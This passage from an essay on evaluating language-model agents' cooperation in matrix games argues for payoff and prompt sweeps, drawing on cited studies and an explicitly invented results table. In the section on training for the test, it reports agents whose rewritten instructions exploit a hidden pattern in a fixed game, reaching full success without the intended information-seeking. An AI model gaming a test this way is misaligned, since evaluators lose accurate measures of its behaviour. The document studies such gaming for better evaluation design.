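| x = 2 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| x = 7 | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| x = 9 | 95 | 96 | 95 |

| Line | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The registered claim, its tolerance and the verdict for each model | At x = 2, where cooperation is risk-dominant, copies cooperate in at least 70% of first rounds, and rescaling from 1 changes the rate by at most 10 points. Model N: holds. Model M: the first part holds, the second fails. |
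| Region tested | Every level of every feature, and the number of dyads | Three costs and three scales; five wordings; both orders of the options; 1,800 dyads per model |
| Per-model curves | Rates for each model, with invariance and responsiveness separate | Rates as above. Largest change from scale 1: M 16 points, N 1 point. Fall from x = 2 to x = 9 at scale 1: M 57 points, N 1 point. |
| Worst case | The condition that departs furthest from the claim, its interval and a repeat | Model M at x = 2 and scale 0.01: 16 points below scale 1 (90% interval 12 to 20). A repeat with 200 new dyads gave 78% cooperation. |
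| Failures | Unreadable replies, unfinished games and failed comprehension checks, by cell | All first-round replies were readable. Later, 31 of Model M's games stopped on an unreadable reply, 24 of them at scale 0.01. Both models answered the payoff questions correctly. |
| Not varied | Features that might matter and stayed fixed | English only; no persona; no known end; two actions; no other opponents; one reasoning setting |

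These invented results would support this summary: "In English prompts with no persona and a 75 per cent chance of another round, Model N cooperated with a copy of itself in at least 95 per cent of first rounds at every cost and scale tested. Model M cooperated much less as the cost rose, and at the lowest cost it also cooperated less when the payoffs were small fractions." They would not support calling Model N more cooperative in general, because each model played only against copies of itself.

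## Whether sweeps should be a standard part of evaluation

A sweep like the hypothetical one for Models M and N takes many more games than measuring a single cooperation rate, and it supports a more cautious conclusion. Whether researchers should have to run one depends mainly on what they want to claim.

### The argument for requiring sweeps

The argument starts from the use of cooperation rates to predict how agents will behave. Affonso treats these rates as part of a model's "strategic personality" and bases practical advice on them. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3 per cent of decisions and GPT-5 Mini in 6.3 per cent, so he warns that a company upgrading from one to the other would get an agent that "defects 33 times more frequently". By the published rates it would defect about twice as often, in 94 per cent of decisions instead of 50. Both comparisons use laboratory rates to predict how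 the agent will deal with suppliers. Han and colleagues point to a similar use in mathematical models of mixed populations of people and machines, which take the machines' cooperativeness as a given number and calculate where the population will settle.

Cooperation rates also change with experimental choices that should not matter. Rescaling the payoffs changed Grok's rate by 64 points, and rewriting a persona as bullet points changed GPT-5.2's by 75. By comparison, the gap between the least and most cooperative of Affonso's 25 models was 70 points. Some models' rates barely changed in the same tests, but an experimenter can't tell beforehand which ones will be stable.

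The last premise is that deployed agents face many different payoffs, options and numbers of rounds. A purchasing agent may haggle over cents with one supplier and thousands of dollars with another, and deal with some suppliers once and others every week. It can usually walk away from a deal. Affonso supports this premise with launched products, such as the shopping assistants of Perplexity and Amazon, rather than records of the situations these agents face. The premise is still hard to doubt, because a single payoff table could not describe even a month of purchasing.

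If these premises hold, a cooperation rate from one setting cannot support a general claim about a model. They do not imply that every experiment needs a sweep, because a claim about a single setting, such as "In this game, with this prompt, the model cooperated in 80 per cent of decisions", can be true without one.

### An audit that grows with the claim

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, a position paper by the four researchers who tested the persona layouts, turns this argument into a rule that sets the amount of testing by the type of claim. Exploratory work, which only suggests ideas, should show that its result does not come from a single prompt, random seed or model. Causal claims need tests of how the experimenter described the agents, their memory, their interaction, their environment and the measurements. Claims that might guide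 policy need the most testing. More testing is also needed when the stakes are higher or the simulation is more open-ended.

To help researchers choose what to vary, the paper lists thirteen dimensions under the name TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). Eight change the simulation itself, such as the model, the agents' memory or the network that connects them. The other five change only the presentation, such as the text format or the order of the instructions. Researchers do not need to vary all thirteen. The paper recommends that they vary what their claim depends on, try several alternatives instead of two, and test several model families before writing about "LLM agents" in general.

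The planning form described earlier, the Social Simulation Audit Card, ends in one of four verdicts: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive. The claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably was implementation-sensitive, because changing the layout of the persona could overturn it. In the simulated social network, the claim that an echo chamber forms is scope-limited. The share of interactions between like-minded users rose from 46 to 54 per cent when the starting network linked slightly more users who agreed with each other. Real networks also differ in this way, so the claim holds for some networks but not others.

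The position paper concerns simulations of human behaviour and excludes systems built for evaluation, so an evaluator of AI agents needs to adapt it. An effect of prompt layout is an error in a simulation of people because it hides the behaviour under study. When an evaluator is testing the model itself, the model's users would want to know about the effect, so the evaluator should report it as a result.

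The other adjustment concerns payoffs, which are not among the examples of things to vary. Han and colleagues partly fill this gap by recommending that studies of language models in games report sensitivity to payoff scale as a standard measure. Rescaling payoffs is a good test because theory predicts that it has no effect, whereas researchers can dispute whether a reworded persona still means the same thing. The evidence behind the recommendation comes from one game and one family of prompts, so it gives good reason to measure scale sensitivity in other settings but little indication of how large it will be.

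### What published studies vary

According to the position paper, the field has no shared standard for how robust a claim must be. Researchers vary their games, but each group varies different things.

| Study | Varied | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Four dilemmas; mediators, contracts, repetition and reputation; continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma | One payoff table for each dilemma |
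| Affonso | 38 games, with four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game; opponents; option letters | An announced last round in the main repeated games |
| Akata and colleagues | Labels, units, cover stories, goals, length and payoffs | The model in these checks, GPT-4 |
| Han and colleagues | Payoff scale, language, persona | Ten announced rounds, two actions, a copy as opponent |
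| Ye and colleagues | Layout of the persona, wording of the game, format of the history, opponents | Payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0; ten rounds; two actions |

Affonso registered cover stories, goals and personality instructions but did not run them at scale. Such variations are easy to drop when money or time runs short, because the main comparison looks complete without them.

These studies use different models, prompts and measures, so readers can't combine them into one large sweep. If Grok is sensitive to scale in one study and GPT-5.2 is sensitive to layout in another, we still don't know whether either model is sensitive to both.

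Outside research papers, evaluations rarely test cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found only two entries on multi-agent settings among the hundreds of benchmarks that three popular leaderboards tracked in April 2026. These were Vending-Bench and a group of financial knowledge tests. A rule about sweeps would therefore apply mostly to academic work at present.

### Cost, and what an audit buys

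Sweeps cost the most for the models that people most want to know about. Affonso's nine frontier models played each combination only once, so adding conditions on the same budget would have meant fewer models or fewer games. Sweeps also have to be repeated for each new model. Within Google's Gemini family, cooperation rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, so a sweep of the older model would have been a poor guide to the newer one. If sweeps were required, a small laboratory might reasonably decide that it couldn't afford to study cooperation.

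The position paper replies that modest claims need only modest audits, and that if a study lists what it left untested, others can fill the gaps. It also calls for shared libraries of ready-made variations. The objection is weak for small models that answer with a single letter, since even a large sweep of them takes little compute. For models that reason at length, it matters whether laboratories can divide the work, which they can do only if their studies share some conditions.

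Repeating an audit may also give different results. In the position paper's social network, doubling the number of posts each user saw strengthened GPT-5.2's echo chamber, while the chance that a user was active in a given round had no significant effect. In the later experiments by Ye and colleagues, the chance of being active had a significant effect on GPT-5.2's network and the number of posts did not. The later experiments corrected for the number of tests and matched their runs by random seed, which may explain part of the reversal. The verdict on the echo chamber also changed from scope-limited to inconclusive. One audit by one team is therefore weak evidence about which settings matter, particularly where the effects are small.

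Researchers could also object that every method is sensitive to something. Survey results depend on the sample, and computer simulations depend on their starting values. The position paper agrees, but replies that other fields have developed routine checks for their own weak points. Machine-learning researchers test on data they held back from training, and social scientists use multiverse analysis. Experiments with language models are also sensitive to the text of the prompt, so they need a routine check for that too.

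### A finding that passed its checks

Some findings hold under nearly every variation that researchers try. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first defection. They then shuffled the order of the options, changed their letters, and replaced points with dollars or coins. They also added two cover stories, stated the goal explicitly, lengthened the game, and described the outcomes in words instead of numbers. The pattern held. Across the combinations of letters and units, both players cooperated in at most 10 per cent of rounds, except in two combinations that used coins. The behaviour also persisted when the payoffs changed. If most findings are this robust, compulsory sweeps would mainly confirm what researchers already believed.

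But we can trust this finding only because Akata and colleagues ran the checks. Nothing in the original ten rounds showed that it would pass them. The claim was also fairly narrow, since it concerned one model's reaction to one early defection. And because GPT-4 hardly cooperated at all in that situation, the checks could not have detected a variation that made it even less forgiving.

One change to the prompt, mentioning that the other player can make mistakes, led GPT-4 to cooperate again. This gave GPT-4 a reason to forgive, so the result limits the claim that it is unforgiving to opponents whose defections look deliberate. It does not show that the original result was an accident of wording. To predict how GPT-4 would treat a new opponent, a reader needs to know about this change as well as the ones that left it unforgiving.

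### Responding to incentives is not a fault

An agent that cooperates less when it must give up more of its payoff to do so is behaving sensibly. A rule that counted every change in the cooperation rate as a failure would favour agents that ignore the payoffs.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, shows how closely some recent models follow incentives. In his game, each of two agents has to choose an option without knowing which one is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out. An agent can answer a question of its own for a reward of 0.35. Or it can give up that reward and pay a cost k to discover the other agent's unsafe option and post a warning. For one test, Malenfant scripted the partner so that paying always made the team succeed and not paying always made it fail. Success was worth 1 point in total, of which the tested agent received a share α. Paying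 was therefore in the agent's own interest only if

α > 0.35 + k.

He varied both the share and the cost. Across nine costs, the share at which each model switched to paying differed from the predicted share by an average of only 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nemotron paid in none of 405 decisions when its share was 0.05 below the break-even point, and in 404 of 405 when it was 0.05 above.

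A sweep that scores invariance and responsiveness separately avoids wrongly labelling these models fragile because their behaviour changed. Malenfant's results also show why one or two incentive levels are not enough. Opus paid in 15 per cent of decisions just below the break-even point, but in 46 per cent of all decisions in which paying left it worse off. It must therefore have paid more often at some of the smaller shares, where it lost more. A test close to the break-even point would have suggested that Opus carefully followed its own interest, but a wider test shows that it often helped at its own expense.

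With a scripted partner, Claude Fable 5 paid in 98 per cent of the decisions in which paying left it worse off, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In the full game, it paid 56 per cent of the time when paying was free, 6 per cent at a cost of 0.15 and never at 0.40. An evaluator might therefore call Fable too generous after running only the scripted version, or stingy after running only the full game.

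### Matrix games and the work agents do

Customers won't ask an agent to choose between Option J and Option F for 3 points, as a matrix game does. Affonso acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the dispositions he measured carry over to conversations with real money at stake. Running 700 versions of the same matrix game would describe behaviour in matrix games more precisely, but it wouldn't test whether that behaviour carries over. On this view, the money would be better spent on one realistic negotiation.

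The objection is right that stable behaviour across payoff tables is no evidence that an agent will behave the same way in a contract dispute. But if a model's cooperation rate depends on whether a penalty is 6 or 0.06, the rate is unlikely to predict conduct in a different task, and a cheap sweep can reveal this before anyone pays for an expensive, realistic study. The position paper similarly argues that a finding from a simulation should be stable before researchers try to validate it against reality.

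Realistic tests also have more settings than matrix games, and those settings can matter just as much. In Ye and colleagues' social network, rewriting the users' personas changed the share of interactions between like-minded users in all four models. A negotiation test with one product, one budget and one deadline has the same weakness as a matrix game with one payoff table. The objection is therefore a reason to run sweeps on a different task. A company that wants a purchasing agent would learn more from a simulated purchase with several prices, deadlines and sellers than from hundreds of versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

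### Models that recognise the game

Affonso, like Akata and colleagues, labelled the options with neutral letters, which hides the name of the game but not its structure. In one of Affonso's examples, GPT-5 Nano had to choose between J and F and explained that "the dominant strategy is to defect", although the prompt contained neither "dominant" nor "defect".

Recognition is a serious problem for sweeps because it can affect every condition. A model might recognise the prisoner's dilemma each time and repeat what it has read about the game. Its behaviour would then be stable across the sweep, even with more payoff tables added, but change when the same incentives appeared in a dispute between two shopkeepers.

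Cooperation rates in the rescaling experiment changed with the scale, so the models were not simply reciting one answer. But a model might recognize the textbook game when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and not when they are 0.17, 0.1, 0.07 and 0. An experimenter can test this by including a disguised version of the game in the sweep. For example, two shops might each decide whether to keep to an agreed price, with the profits mentioned in the story instead of listed as outcomes. If the cooperation rate matches that of the plain game, recognition probably makes little difference. Otherwise, the disguised version is the better guide to deployment, where nobody announces the payoffs. Several stories are safer than one, because a story can introduce considerations of its own, as the criminal interrogation seems to have done.

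### Training for the test

If every evaluator used the same payoffs, numbers of rounds and opponents, developers could train their models on those settings. They might do so by accident, since published prompts can end up in training data.

Malenfant shows how a fixed test can reward a shortcut. In the standard version of his game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, although no prompt mentioned this. He used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. With the new instructions, the success rate of teams of Muse Spark 1.1 agents rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while the rate at which the agents paid to find the unsafe option fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. The new instructions relied on the pattern, so the agents could succeed without helping each other. The success rate dropped to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant broke the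 link between visible value and safety, and to zero when he reversed it.

Models can be trained for a fixed sweep, which is a good reason not to publish a permanent list of conditions. This risk doesn't favor using a single fixed game, because that is even easier to train for. A standard could instead specify how to draw the conditions. For example, it could require three payoff tables drawn at random for each evaluation, with one on each side of the risk-dominance threshold and a rescaled copy of one of them.

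Training for a sufficiently varied test may also help. Malenfant's method, CREDIT, improves an agent's instructions by replaying situations that look identical to the agent but have different unsafe options. In all five models he tried, the resulting agents kept giving up some of their payoff for information, whichever way visible value and safety were related. He changed only the instructions, and he tested information-seeking rather than cooperation, so it is still unclear whether training models on varied payoffs would make cooperation similarly dependable.

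### Three possible rules

Journals, conferences and benchmark organisers could require a sweep of every study that measures cooperation. This rule would be simple to enforce, but it would waste a lot of effort. Researchers testing whether contracts work better than mediators need to check whether that ranking holds in other games, but they have less need to know how each model reacts to tiny payoffs. Exploratory work would become slower and more expensive. Researchers who only wanted to comply could also choose conditions in which the results were unlikely to change much.

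A narrower rule would require sweeps only for claims about a model's disposition, such as "this model is cooperative". This is close to the position paper's proposal, and it directs the effort to the claims that need it. Its weakness is that authors decide how to phrase their claims. A paper could report a rate of 71.5 per cent without any wording that suggests a trait, and others could still quote the number as a measure of the model's disposition.

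The third possibility is to require anyone who publishes a cooperation rate for a named model to test a small set of conditions, with everything else optional. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, six conditions would cover the main risks. The first is a baseline, and each of the other five changes one thing about it.

| Condition | Set-up | Expected cooperation of a self-interested agent |
|---|---|---|
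| Baseline | T = 15, R = 10, P = 5, S = 0; stopping probability 0.1; opponent is a copy | |
| Small payoffs | All payoffs multiplied by 0.01 | Same |
| Costly cooperation | T = 19, P = 9 | Lower |
| Short game | Stopping probability 0.8 | Lower |
| New layout | Same instructions as a bulleted list | Same |
| Constant defector | A program that always defects | Lower after the first round |

With 100 games per condition, the core takes 600 games. At the prices Han and colleagues paid, this would cost about $1 for GPT-5.4 Nano and $20 for Grok 4.20. A model that wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each move would cost about $60 at $10 per million tokens. Each condition in which the model plays a copy of itself gives 200 first-round choices, enough to estimate the difference between two conditions to within about 10 percentage points.

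The core changes one thing at a time, so it would miss a model that reacts to small payoffs only in short games. It also has no disguised version of the game and no third action. Other games would need their own cores. For reinforcement learners, most of the conditions would require new training runs, which could take far more compute than playing the games.

Even so, the core is the best general rule of the three. It applies whenever a study publishes a number, so researchers couldn't avoid it by wording their claims carefully, and the shared conditions would let readers compare studies that currently have almost nothing in common. Claims about a model's general disposition would still need a full sweep, with conditions that the developer could not have seen in advance. For Affonso's 25 models, the core would have taken 15,000 games, compared with the 51,906 in his published data.
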